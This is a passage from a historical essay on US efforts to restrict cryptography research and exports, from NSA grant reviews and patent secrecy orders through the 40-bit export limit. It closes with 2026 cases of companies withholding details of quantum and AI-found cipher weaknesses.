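Grants gave the government a way to influence research before anyone had results to publish or patent. In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether the law allowed only the NSA to fund work on cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Two NSA representatives visited the NSF in May 1977, and an NSF official agreed to send the agency any proposals on cryptography for review. He insisted that the NSA give reasons if it advised against a grant, and the NSF kept the final decision.

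Reviewing proposals proved a poor way to spot dangerous discoveries. The NSA had approved an earlier application from Ronald Rivest, who used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest could hardly have described RSA in the application, because he had not yet invented it.

The NSA examined the next proposals more closely. In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to the NSF about new proposals from Leonard Adleman and Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA. He said that publishing the probable results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about getting funding from it. Adleman refused because he feared that the NSA would classify his research.

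The NSF approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980, with new conditions. (Landau later wrote that Adleman was denied the money, which doesn't fit the dates in Wallerstein's account.) Adleman had to tell the NSF immediately about any results that might need to be classified, let it review them before publication, and wait up to 60 days for the outcome. If the government classified the results, he had to help it secure all his notes and papers. The NSF could not classify anything itself, so it would pass suspect results to an agency that could. It said it expected this to happen very rarely.

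MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the same clause. It thought the wording conflicted with its own policy on cryptography research. It also thought the clause served no purpose, because its researchers already sent the NSA their papers when they circulated them to colleagues for comment. The university and the NSF agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant on 25 September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

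The clause depended on the researcher recognising that a result was dangerous, which is hard for someone who isn't allowed to know what the NSA can break. An executive order that President Reagan signed in April 1982 had the same weakness, because it told researchers with government grants to protect any information they believed needed classifying.

Boak thought the government had not used its financial power very forcefully. It paid for the overwhelming majority of serious academic work on cryptography, but the officials who awarded the grants mostly came from universities and sympathised with them. Inman did get the Office of Naval Research, a military funder, to promise to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Corrigan-Gibbs points out that funders often don't have to explain why they reject a proposal, so it is hard to tell how much research this prevented. The NSA also set up its own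 programme of unclassified grants, which made its first award in the 1982 financial year. By then a study group had proposed that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency.

### An order on work that was already public

In 1986 Uriel Feige, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir of the Weizmann Institute in Israel devised a new way for people to prove their identity. Anyone who sees a password or card number can use it. *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* showed how someone could instead prove that they know a secret without revealing anything about it.

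*Zero knowledge example* (McCurley, 1998) gives a simple version with small numbers. A card issuer multiplies two primes, 17 and 29, and publishes the product, 493, but keeps the primes secret. Alice chooses a secret number, 50. She squares it, divides by 493 and publishes the remainder, 35. With large enough numbers, working back from the remainder to Alice's secret number is as hard as finding the two primes.

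To identify herself to a shop, Alice picks a new random number, say 60. She squares it, divides by 493 and sends the shop the remainder, 149. The shop tosses a coin. If it lands on heads, the shop asks for the random number and checks that 60² leaves a remainder of 149. If it lands on tails, the shop asks for the random number multiplied by the secret. Alice calculates 60 × 50 = 3,000, divides by 493 and sends the remainder, 42. The shop doesn't know the 60, so it can't work out the 50. But it can check that 42² and 149 × 35 both leave a remainder of 285 when divided by 493.

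An impostor who correctly guesses how the coin will land can prepare numbers that pass the check. No one can prepare for both results without knowing the secret, because the secret can be calculated from the two answers. The impostor has a one in two chance of passing each round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20. An eavesdropper gains nothing from listening, since anyone could invent an equally convincing record by choosing the results of the coin tosses in advance.

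The full scheme uses several secrets at once and needs fewer rounds. Feige and colleagues estimated that it was about 100 times faster than methods based on RSA, so a cheap chip in a credit card or passport could run it. The scheme proves who someone is and does not hide their messages, so it had little to do with the NSA's main fear.

The three men applied for a US patent on 9 July 1986. That summer they described the scheme at universities in Israel, Europe and the United States, at an international congress of mathematicians in Berkeley and at a cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. The Patent Office had six months to impose a secrecy order. It imposed one at the US Army's request on 6 January 1987, three days before the deadline.

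The order required Shamir and his colleagues to warn every American who had learned of the work that disclosing it could mean two years in prison, and to give the Patent Office the names of the foreigners who knew about it. They had submitted a paper to a conference in New York, and Shamir wrote to the organisers that they were supposed to destroy their copies.

The organisers told colleagues, and some of them telephoned the NSA, as did a New York Times reporter. The Patent Office withdrew the order within two days but did not officially tell Shamir for another month and a half. The NSA would not comment, but Shamir believed it had intervened in his favour. Landau suspected the agency wanted to protect its good relations with academics, who by then were sending it their papers.

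The official reason for the withdrawal was that the inventors were not American. According to Defense Department spokesmen, the Army's reviewers had not known this, or that the work was already public. They saw the application only because it mentioned "potential military applications", which required the Patent Office to send it to all the defense agencies. NSA cryptologists knew the facts, but no one had consulted them.

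Meanwhile, Outerbridge encouraged members of his online group to write to Israel for the forbidden paper, which he said was sure to become a collector's item. Shamir presented the work to about 300 computer scientists in New York in May. He thanked the Army's anonymous reviewers for being so counterproductive.

### Why the orders failed to stop researchers

Secrecy orders worked when inventors kept quiet until they had a patent, but academics wanted to share their work as soon as possible. An agency could take up to six months to examine an application, and by then the inventor might have described the idea to hundreds of people. The law also gave researchers a reason to avoid the Patent Office. The House committee observed that an inventor without defence connections could either publish and give up ownership, or apply for a patent and risk having the government suppress the idea.

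Inman wanted a law that would restrict cryptography research directly, much as the Atomic Energy Act restricts work on nuclear weapons. The NSA's internal history called his draft bill "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research. Boak thought another obstacle was that the public did not see ciphers as dangerous in the way it saw atomic bombs. Hellman doubted that even a law would have worked, since researchers would give a hundred talks before submitting a paper.

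When an agency tried to silence a researcher, the attempt became news. A university could call on lawyers, other academics and reporters, while the NSA could not explain its objections without revealing what it was trying to protect. Publicity was the closest thing researchers had to an effective appeal, and it worked faster than the official appeal process was likely to.

These failures probably did the NSA less harm than it had feared. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs decades later that few buyers outside governments had wanted strong encryption at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than he had expected. He had also come to worry that encryption was spreading too slowly. After hackers stole parts of the F-35 fighter jet's design, he said that if he could do it over, he would ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies.

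### Orders that stay out of sight

The three orders on Davida, the Seattle engineers and the Israelis were unusual. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted that most secrecy orders apply to inventions developed with government support. A defence contractor has little reason to protest, because it can still sell the invention to the government and may hope for more contracts. Its engineers are also used to secrecy and don't need to publish to advance their careers.

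Aftergood's figures show that the public cases are unusual. Only 76 of the 674 orders imposed in the five years to September 2024 applied to private inventors, whom the Patent Office calls "John Does". The Navy requested more than half of the 674. The NSA requested only two, both in the final year, though other agencies may also have requested orders on encryption.

Some secrecy orders held for many years. A patent application filed in 1936 for a hand-operated cipher device stayed secret until 2000, long after the device became obsolete. In November 1963 the Patent Office imposed an order on radar-absorbing tiles that a Michigan company made for the F-111 warplane, and no dispute seems to have made them public. But the tiles were already classified, so the order may have added little protection. The company told the Air Force in June 1970 that the material would be ideal for civilian antenna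 work, and the Air Force declassified the tiles that September, but the order stayed in force until February 1975.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether an unpublicized secrecy order protected a valuable secret or suppressed something harmless that nobody got round to releasing. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out that the government has not released the criteria it now uses, so the public does not know what kinds of inventions the orders cover.

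## Voluntary review of cryptography papers since 1980

After secrecy orders against academics and Inman's draft law had both failed, the NSA asked researchers to cooperate. It had no legal power to make them submit independent work for review before publication, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), a study for Congress. Inman warned in 1979 of "a very real and critical danger" from unrestrained public discussion, according to a lecture slide from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. After protests over the Davida and Seattle orders, the NSA asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to look for a compromise.

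### The Public Cryptography Study Group

The council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists from the professional societies, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. George Davida was also a member. The National Science Foundation, which was then arguing with the NSA about research grants, paid for the group.

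Wallerstein writes that the group's members at first refused to take the need for national security restrictions as given, but eventually accepted it as a working hypothesis. They could not test this hypothesis because the group never sought security clearances, so the NSA could not show them the secrets it wanted to protect.

The group first considered a compulsory system, which the NSA backed. Anyone writing a paper about cryptography would have had to send it to the agency before publication, and the agency would have defined what counted as cryptography. The members rejected this, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought that researchers were more likely to cooperate if they had a choice.

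Compulsory review might not have worked anyway. The nearest precedent was the Atomic Energy Act, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is created, even by someone with no connection to the government. In 1979 the government sued under the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that the article drew on publicly available sources. The court issued an injunction, but lifted it when a newspaper printed similar information.

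In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review, in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The NSA would consult the technical societies about which subjects to cover. It would reply promptly and explain any objections as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

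### Objections from both sides

Davida cast the only vote against the plan and wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued, among other things, that no one could easily separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. Boak conceded much the same point in his 1981 lecture to NSA staff. Mathematicians who study computational complexity (how much work a calculation requires) often work on problems very similar to those a good cipher poses. If the agency had asked to see everything of possible use to a codebreaker, it would have been reviewing a large part of mathematics.

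Davida also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that cryptography needed government controls. The NSA's review was still voluntary in 1996. Landau, in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, wrote that mathematicians were losing their freedom from government control through the agreement, as physicists had at Los Alamos and biologists had in 1976, when the National Institutes of Health regulated experiments with recombinant DNA.

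The NSA was unhappy for other reasons. It worried about the precedent, and it thought it was risky to review a paper at the same time as a journal did, presumably because the journal's referees would already have copies. Above all, it feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through the system. It expected this risk to grow as commercial interest drew more researchers into the field.

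Voluntary review offers little protection against a dangerous paper that reports a major discovery, because the researcher has strong reasons to publish before a rival does and no duty to wait.

### What the NSA objected to

By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them had implications for national security, and both cases ended in an agreement that satisfied everyone involved. By 1984, the total was about 200. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that the agency had challenged nine of these, and that their authors changed six and withdrew three.

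The NSA therefore objected to between 4% and 5% of papers by either count. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that, according to the NSA's spokeswoman, the agency approved about 93%. If she was counting in the same way, objections had become slightly more common. The National Research Council found in 1996 that the trial, which the study group had meant to last two years, was still running. The NSA had asked for only a few changes, and academic research showed no apparent long-term harm.

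The agency probably saw a large share of the field's work in the early years, since researchers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year in 1982. Boak had expected the agency to depend more on the goodwill of influential academics than on laws or money. He noticed that university governing bodies were more willing to accept some responsibility for national security than many of the professors he called "young Turks".

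However, these figures leave out anyone who ignored the NSA and anyone who avoided a subject because they expected an objection. The published counts also don't identify the three withdrawn papers or show when someone else published similar results, so it is impossible to work out how much lead time the NSA gained.

### Ralph Merkle's cipher paper

Merkle, one of the two students who stood on stage at Cornell while Hellman presented their work, had moved to Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto by 1989. He had designed some ciphers to run on ordinary computers, most of which had no encryption hardware. His paper, "A Software Encryption Function", appears in Gilmore's *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (1989), a message to an online discussion group.

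IBM had designed DES for hardware. A purpose-built chip can look up values in all eight DES S-boxes at once, but an ordinary processor has to do the lookups one at a time. Merkle estimated that this and other features made DES five to ten times slower in software than an equally secure cipher designed for software.

Merkle's main cipher, Khufu, took advantage of the fact that the lookups had to happen in sequence. It splits a 64-bit block into two halves and uses eight bits of the left half to choose one of 256 entries in a table. It combines that entry with the right half, the way DES combines strings of bits. Then it rotates the left half, so that its next lookup uses eight different bits, and swaps the halves. Merkle expected most users to repeat this 16, 24 or 32 times, with a new table after every eight rounds.

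Each lookup therefore depends on the results of earlier ones, and a small change in the message spreads quickly. DES does 128 lookups, eight at a time, so a change can pass through only 16 in succession. Merkle pointed out that doing the same 128 lookups one after another would give a chain eight times as long.

Khufu's tables are also secret, because the cipher generates them from the user's key, which can be up to 512 bits long. Merkle's design could encrypt 4 to 8 million bits a second on a Sun workstation. The paper included a second cipher, Khafre, which suited short messages, and Snefru, a method for reducing a file to a short fingerprint. Anyone could recalculate the fingerprint to check whether a virus or an intruder had altered the file.

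Merkle thought IBM should have published its rules for choosing the DES S-boxes, to settle suspicions about a hidden weakness. This may have made his paper more sensitive, since the NSA had restricted information about the S-boxes.

Xerox circulated the paper for several months without conditions. The company also showed it to government officials because it wanted a licence to export a program. Xerox told Markoff that the NSA then asked the company not to publish the paper. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing it. If Xerox's account is right, the objection arose from an export application, where the agency had real power, so Xerox had more reason to comply than a professor who had volunteered a manuscript.

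John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, believed the NSA had threatened to stop buying from a division of Xerox. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, said the company had made a business decision that had nothing to do with pressure from the agency.

Rumours about the ciphers' design were already spreading, and on 28 June 1989 Gilmore passed them on to the discussion group in *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*. On 13 July Merkle phoned Gilmore to say that Xerox would not let him submit the paper to a journal. One of the paper's reviewers had given Gilmore a copy, and Gilmore posted it that day on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that carried it to more than 8,000 sites around the world.

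The export rules did not apply to published information that anyone could buy, so just before Gilmore posted the text, he offered printed copies for $10 each. He argued that this made the paper a publication, which he could legally send abroad. He faced no criminal charges, and Xerox did not sue. Merkle had not asked him to release the paper, and wrote to the sites to say he disagreed with what Gilmore had done.

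The NSA's objection delayed the paper by a few months at most and led to coverage in the *New York Times*. Xerox had agreed to hold the paper back, but its agreement did not bind the reviewers who already had copies, and one of them disclosed the paper. Davida told Markoff that the agency had "bullied the academic community" and held back an American encryption industry. Other researchers considered the voluntary arrangement workable, and many universities and companies still took part in it.

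### How the field outgrew the arrangement

Wallerstein doubted in 1982 that other sciences could copy the scheme, because it depended on three unusual features of cryptography. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and they wrote fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the research and used it in its own work, so it could judge a paper's importance. Finally, few papers caused difficulty.

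Cryptography research spread beyond the small circle of colleagues. By 1987, the Office of Technology Assessment found that companies were developing their own expertise in cryptography and that business interest had become international. In 1990, Biham and Shamir published their work on differential cryptanalysis, the breakthrough paper that the NSA had feared. Shamir worked in Israel, so a request to American authors would not have stopped it. By 2026, a single online archive was receiving more than 600 cryptography papers a year.

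The NSA remained technically competent, but researchers had less reason to treat it as the natural judge of their work. In 1986 it announced that it would stop endorsing DES products and instead supply companies and civilian agencies with its own secret ciphers. Some in industry worried that the NSA would be able to read their messages. The dispute helped persuade Congress to pass the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave responsibility for civilian standards to the Commerce Department agency now called NIST rather than to the NSA.

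It is harder to say whether difficult papers stayed rare, because that depends on which papers the NSA considered difficult. By the early 1990s, researchers were publishing attacks on DES itself, and if the NSA had treated every such paper as a problem, it would have been objecting to an entire branch of cryptography research.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Wallerstein wrote his account for a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, that was examining similar disputes in other fields. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a meeting of optical engineers, and universities were also objecting to restrictions on foreign students and visitors.

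The panel reported the same year. It concluded that a policy of "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security. It accepted that a few areas of unclassified research could not be completely open, and recommended that the government control those through the terms of its research contracts.

President Reagan responded on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, or NSDD-189. Its basic rule was that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded basic research at universities and laboratories, the government had to classify it. The funding agency had to decide whether to classify the research before awarding the grant, and to review that decision periodically.

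The new directive gave researchers more certainty than the clause in Adleman's 1980 grant, which made him responsible for spotting results that might need to be secret. A scientist could now find out before starting whether a project was open. But an agency still had to predict what basic research would discover, which the NSA had already failed to do with Rivest's grant.

The directive also had a large exception for restrictions under existing laws, including the export controls that had caused much of the original dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore concluded that the directive had failed to resolve the issue. The directive covered only government-funded research, so it did not apply to work such as Merkle's at Xerox.

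### Researchers who held back details in 2026

In 2026, several companies chose to withhold or delay results about breaking ciphers. The first was Google, whose researchers had found a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer resources than earlier methods. This form of public-key cryptography protects Bitcoin and many other systems, and it relies on a problem similar to the one behind Williamson's key agreement. Quantum computers use the physics of very small objects to do some calculations, including solving this problem, far faster than ordinary computers can.

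According to Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Google estimated that a machine with 500,000 qubits (quantum bits) could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within 18 minutes. Google's most advanced processor had 105 qubits, so no one could carry out the attack yet.

Google published the size of the quantum circuit (the sequence of operations that the attack requires) but withheld the circuit itself. It had previously published such work in full, according to *What Google's Quantum Paper Means for Crypto* by Succinct, the company whose software Google used for its proof. Google's researchers now feared that attackers could use a detailed blueprint. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* adds that Google consulted the US government.

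Google released a zero-knowledge proof that the circuit existed, using a descendant of the method that the US Army had tried to keep secret in 1987. Symbolic Software (2026) explains that the proof covers point addition, a basic step in elliptic-curve calculations. The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that gave the correct answer for 9,024 test inputs. A fixed procedure generated the inputs, which made it hard for Google to pick cases that suited a faulty circuit. Google could therefore offer evidence without revealing its method, whereas the designers of DES in the 1970s had asked outsiders to trust them.

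The evidence was reliable only if Google's software was correct. Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits published a proof of an apparently much better circuit. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains that the company produced a false proof by exploiting programming errors in Google's code, without making any advance in quantum computing. Google fixed the errors, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Google's caution also had no effect on other researchers. On the day Google released its paper, a team from Oratomic used a public server to post its own findings about quantum attacks.

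AI models have also started to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, and the models' developers have treated the results differently depending on the risk. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) publicly described two new attacks. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used secret-key cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

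On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind NIST's main standards for resisting quantum computers. The Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported in *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) that Anthropic had shown the findings to the US government and some cryptographers before publication. One paper described a new quantum attack on the standards. But Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and that the other three papers supported the standards' security.

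Rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, had spread for two weeks before the papers appeared. The day before publication, 21 American and European cryptographers announced a group to review new attacks and advise on how to disclose them. They wanted AI companies to reveal which attacks had failed and how much computing power the companies had used on each cipher. Confidence in a cipher comes largely from failed attempts to break it, but companies have little reason to publish those failures.

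On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that unreleased models had found other weaknesses in the cryptography used on the internet. *OpenAI, Anthropic* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that they withheld their methods and limited access to the findings. The companies did not say which algorithms the flaws affected, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. They said that NIST's new standards were unaffected, and that they would move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

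The silence gives other organisations time to change their ciphers, but they have to do so in public. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, in March 2027. An attacker may take that as a clue about where to look, although it does not prove that the new weaknesses affect P-256. The time may also be short, because OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses within a few months, and another developer with a similar model could soon do the same.

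## Export licences and the 40-bit limit, 1976–1999

Voluntary review worked only if researchers cooperated, but a company that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed the government's permission. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) argued that the government soon realised it could not control research but could still control which products people used. According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), more than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, so limits on American exports affected users almost everywhere.

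### The Munitions List and its exceptions

The State Department licensed exports of items on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department licensed exports from a separate list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Until 1983, every export of a cryptographic product needed its own State Department licence.

The Commerce Department's list was much easier on sellers than the State Department's. The State Department had no deadline, could refuse a licence on very general grounds and could ignore foreign firms selling the same product. It also asked who the final customer was, which a company selling through shops could not say. No court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, give specific grounds for a refusal and consider what foreign firms already offered. Once a product was on the Commerce list, the government did not review it again.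 A company could ask the State Department to transfer a product to that list.

The NSA advised both departments on the risks to national security. The State Department sometimes refused licences that the NSA was willing to approve, though companies tended to blame the NSA for every refusal. In one case the State Department delayed an export of encryption for an American bank's branch in China because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract.

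The rules targeted products that hide messages. Products that only confirm a user's identity or detect tampering began moving to the Commerce list in 1987, and all had moved by 1990, because officials thought the benefits of spreading them outweighed the drawbacks. Products designed only for banking could use keys of any length. In practice, the State Department usually let American companies use strong encryption in their foreign offices.

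The exemption for authentication products helped less than officials intended, because the same program often checks identities and encrypts messages. Kerberos, a free program that confirms who is logging in to a network, could also encrypt the connection. To avoid breaking the export rules, most sites that distributed its code removed all the cryptography, including the part that checked identities. The State Department and the NSA also claimed control over programs that contained no encryption but let users add their own.

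The export rules covered both written descriptions of algorithms, which counted as technical data, and programs that carried them out, which counted as products. The council knew of only one official explanation of the technical data rules, a State Department newsletter from February 1980. In it, the department exempted basic theory and general mathematics, and said that publishing inside the United States required no approval. But it warned that academic talks, and even informal discussions, needed prior approval if they disclosed cryptologic technical data to foreign nationals.

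This left professors unsure whether they could legally teach cryptography to a class that included foreign graduate students. The government rarely enforced the rule. Some companies told the council that the rule affected them more than it affected universities, because it limited whom they could hire.

### What the NSA's approval rate left out

In the June 1992 letter that Abernathy published, the NSA said it consistently approved more than 90% of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it. The figure left out authentication products, which the Commerce Department handled without consulting the NSA. Including these easy cases would probably have raised the rate.

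More seriously, the licensing figures left out everything that happened before a company applied. Companies usually discussed a product with the NSA first, and some told the National Research Council that they never submitted products because these talks had convinced them they would be turned down. Others negotiated changes. By the time a formal application arrived, the decision was often routine. The figures therefore counted products weakened to satisfy the NSA as approvals and left out products that companies had given up on.

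The NSA's figures for licensing speed had the same flaw. They covered only the few weeks between a formal application and a decision, while companies also counted the time spent in negotiations. Officials told one company that getting a licence to use its own software with its foreign offices would be a formality, but the company was still waiting more than a year later.

Some companies would speak to the council only in confidence, because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next licence application. The State Department did not have to explain its refusals, and some of the reasons were classified, so a company could not easily learn what would be acceptable. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products.

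### The 1992 agreement with software publishers

Licensing each sale was impractical for software that sold in large numbers. The Software Publishers Association, a trade group, asked the President's national security adviser for a faster and more predictable process, and the adviser told the NSA to negotiate. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reports that the NSA compromised after Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free the export of any commercially available encryption program.

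Under the agreement of 17 July 1992, mass-market programs could move to the Commerce list if they encrypted messages using RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key. Both ciphers were trade secrets of RSA Data Security, a California software company. DES, with its 56-bit key, remained off limits for mass-market exports.

The State Department required that the product not let users change the cipher or lengthen the key. The product also could not encrypt the same data with both ciphers, presumably because a second layer would make the message harder to break. If it used public-key encryption to exchange keys, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. To check a product, the department sent the company a test message and a random key, and the product qualified if the company returned the correct encrypted message.

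The council found no technical analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was most likely a political compromise. Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* collected early reactions. Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, estimated that a computer running 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break a message. Avadis Tevanian, of the computer maker NeXT, said that a few hundred of his company's workstations could do it in a day. Dave Banisar, a critic of the export rules, warned that the short key would give users a "false sense of security".

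### How quickly the keys fell

A computer that tests a million keys a second needs 12.7 days to try all 2⁴⁰ values of a 40-bit key and nearly 2,300 years to try all values of a 56-bit key. On average, it will find the right key halfway through.

In August 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French computer research institute INRIA, broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser. He decrypted a recording of someone submitting an order form, with a made-up name and address, in the browser's "secure" mode. His announcement, *SSL challenge -- broken*, says that about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers found the key in 8 days, after trying slightly more than half of the possibilities. They must have tested about 800,000 keys a second. In January 1996 an MIT undergraduate did the same job in the same time with a single graphics computer that cost $83,000.

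A year later, RSA Data Security offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a 40-bit message. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, announced on 28 January that he had done it in just under three and a half hours (Goldberg 1997, *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*). The decrypted message read, "This is why you should use a longer key." He had used about 250 idle machines to test 100 billion keys an hour. He was slightly lucky, since a full search would have taken 11 hours.

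These attackers used ordinary computers, which search for keys inefficiently. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) estimated how long specialised chips would take on average.

| Attacker's budget | Type of chip | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | Programmable, ready-made | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable, ready-made | 12 minutes | 18 months |
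| $300,000 | Custom-made | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom-made | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |

The estimated times to find a 40-bit key may be too short for RC4, which takes more work to set up for each key. Blaze and colleagues thought such differences were equivalent to adding at most about eight bits to the key, which would multiply the times by 256. Even then, an attacker with $10,000 would need only about two days.

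In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group in San Francisco, tested the estimates for DES by building a machine. Officials had said that governments could not read messages encrypted with DES, or that reading one would take several months on multimillion-dollar networks of computers. EFF's machine cost less than $250,000, tested 88 billion keys a second and won another RSA contest in 56 hours. The previous record, set by tens of thousands of computers working together over the internet, was 39 days.

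EFF's machine also found its key sooner than average, after trying only about a quarter of the keys, according to Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length*. At that speed, an average search would take nearly five days, almost 40 times as long as the 1996 estimate for a similar budget. But the machine could try every 40-bit key in 12.5 seconds.

John Gilmore, who had posted Merkle's paper in 1989, led the project. EFF published the full design in a book but kept it off the internet, where posting it might have broken the export rules. In January 1999, EFF (1999) announced that its machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers had together broken another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

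### Why a fixed limit loses its meaning

Blaze and colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months, so each doubling offsets one bit of key length. By that rule, a 40-bit key cost about one twenty-fifth as much to break in 1999 as in 1992, and after 24 years a 56-bit key would cost only as much to break as a 40-bit key had at the start.

The 1992 agreement let industry representatives meet the NSA twice a year to ask for looser limits, but 40 bits was still the general limit for mass-market software four years later. At the end of 1996, a rule in the Federal Register (1996) allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key escrow, in which someone keeps a copy of each key so that the government can obtain it. The government dropped that condition in September 1998, two months after EFF had shown that a small charity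 could break a 56-bit key.

By then, many customers wanted 128-bit keys and had little reason to accept shorter ones, since the longer keys had almost no drawbacks for them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* dates the end of the numerical limits to September 1999, when the government announced that most foreign buyers could buy encryption with keys of any length after a technical review.

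### The compromise in Lotus Notes

Lotus found a way to give foreign customers a longer key that was no harder for the NSA to break. Its program Lotus Notes, which let companies share documents and email, came in a North American edition and a weaker international one. *Re* (Kaufman, 1996), a message to a cryptography mailing list, included the company's explanation of a new scheme for the international edition.

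The program encrypted each document with a 64-bit key. It then encrypted 24 of those bits with a public RSA key that the US government had supplied, and attached the result to the document. The government could recover the 24 bits with its private key and then had to search for only the other 40. Everyone else had to search for all 64, which took about 16.8 million times as long. With a machine as fast as EFF's, the government could have tried every remaining key in seconds, while anyone else would have needed more than six years.

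A user might try to protect a document from the government by deleting the attachment. To prevent this, the recipient's copy of Notes recalculated the attachment from the document's key and refused to decrypt the document if the attachment was missing or wrong. To get around this check, someone would have had to alter the software at both ends.

The recalculation created another risk, because an eavesdropper could encrypt all 16.8 million possible 24-bit values with the government's public key and see which one matched the attachment. He would then have only 40 bits left to find, like the government. Lotus therefore mixed random data with the 24 bits before encrypting them, and sent that data to the recipient in encrypted form.

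Lotus still opposed the export rules and described the scheme openly, but some customers seem not to have noticed. A programmer called Adam wrote on another mailing list that a government, which he thought was Sweden's, had adopted Notes for its email before realising that the NSA had this advantage. He had also found the American government's key inside the program, under the name "Big Brother".

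### One weak version for everyone

Export rules gave companies a strong reason to sell Americans the weak version of their encryption, although American law put no limit on what they could sell at home. In its 1992 letter, the NSA said it knew of no case in which the rules had stopped an American firm from making or using encryption inside the country.

Writing a second version was fairly cheap, but marketing, manufacturing and supporting it for years cost much more. Diffie and Landau add that a stronger domestic version would have shown foreign customers that they were getting a weaker product. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and few people bought a word processor or a spreadsheet for its encryption. Microsoft simply used weaker cryptography in its products, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor.

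Netscape maintained two versions of its browser. It sold one that could use 128-bit keys in boxes in the United States and Canada, and offered one limited to 40-bit keys on the internet, because people abroad could download it. Far more Americans used the weaker version because downloading was much easier. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 with a 40-bit module worldwide. Americans could replace it with a stronger one, but the council expected that many would not.

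Even users with the strong version lost its protection when they wrote to someone without it. Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* warned customers that encrypted mail between the two groups would use the longest key that the exportable software could handle. HCL Software's *The evolution of Notes RSA key sizes* similarly explains that every Lotus Notes user had two pairs of public and private keys, and that the program used the weaker pair whenever one side had an international edition.

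The FBI, which wanted to preserve its wiretaps, also told the council that export controls had quite possibly slowed the spread of encryption products among American buyers and reduced the number sold.

### The government's case

Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their sources to encryption. They wanted to delay its spread and to learn from companies' licence applications how new products worked. For this purpose, the number of users mattered more than whether a determined foreigner could obtain a strong cipher. The council reasoned that two copies of a good encryption program abroad would not threaten national security, but 20 million copies might.

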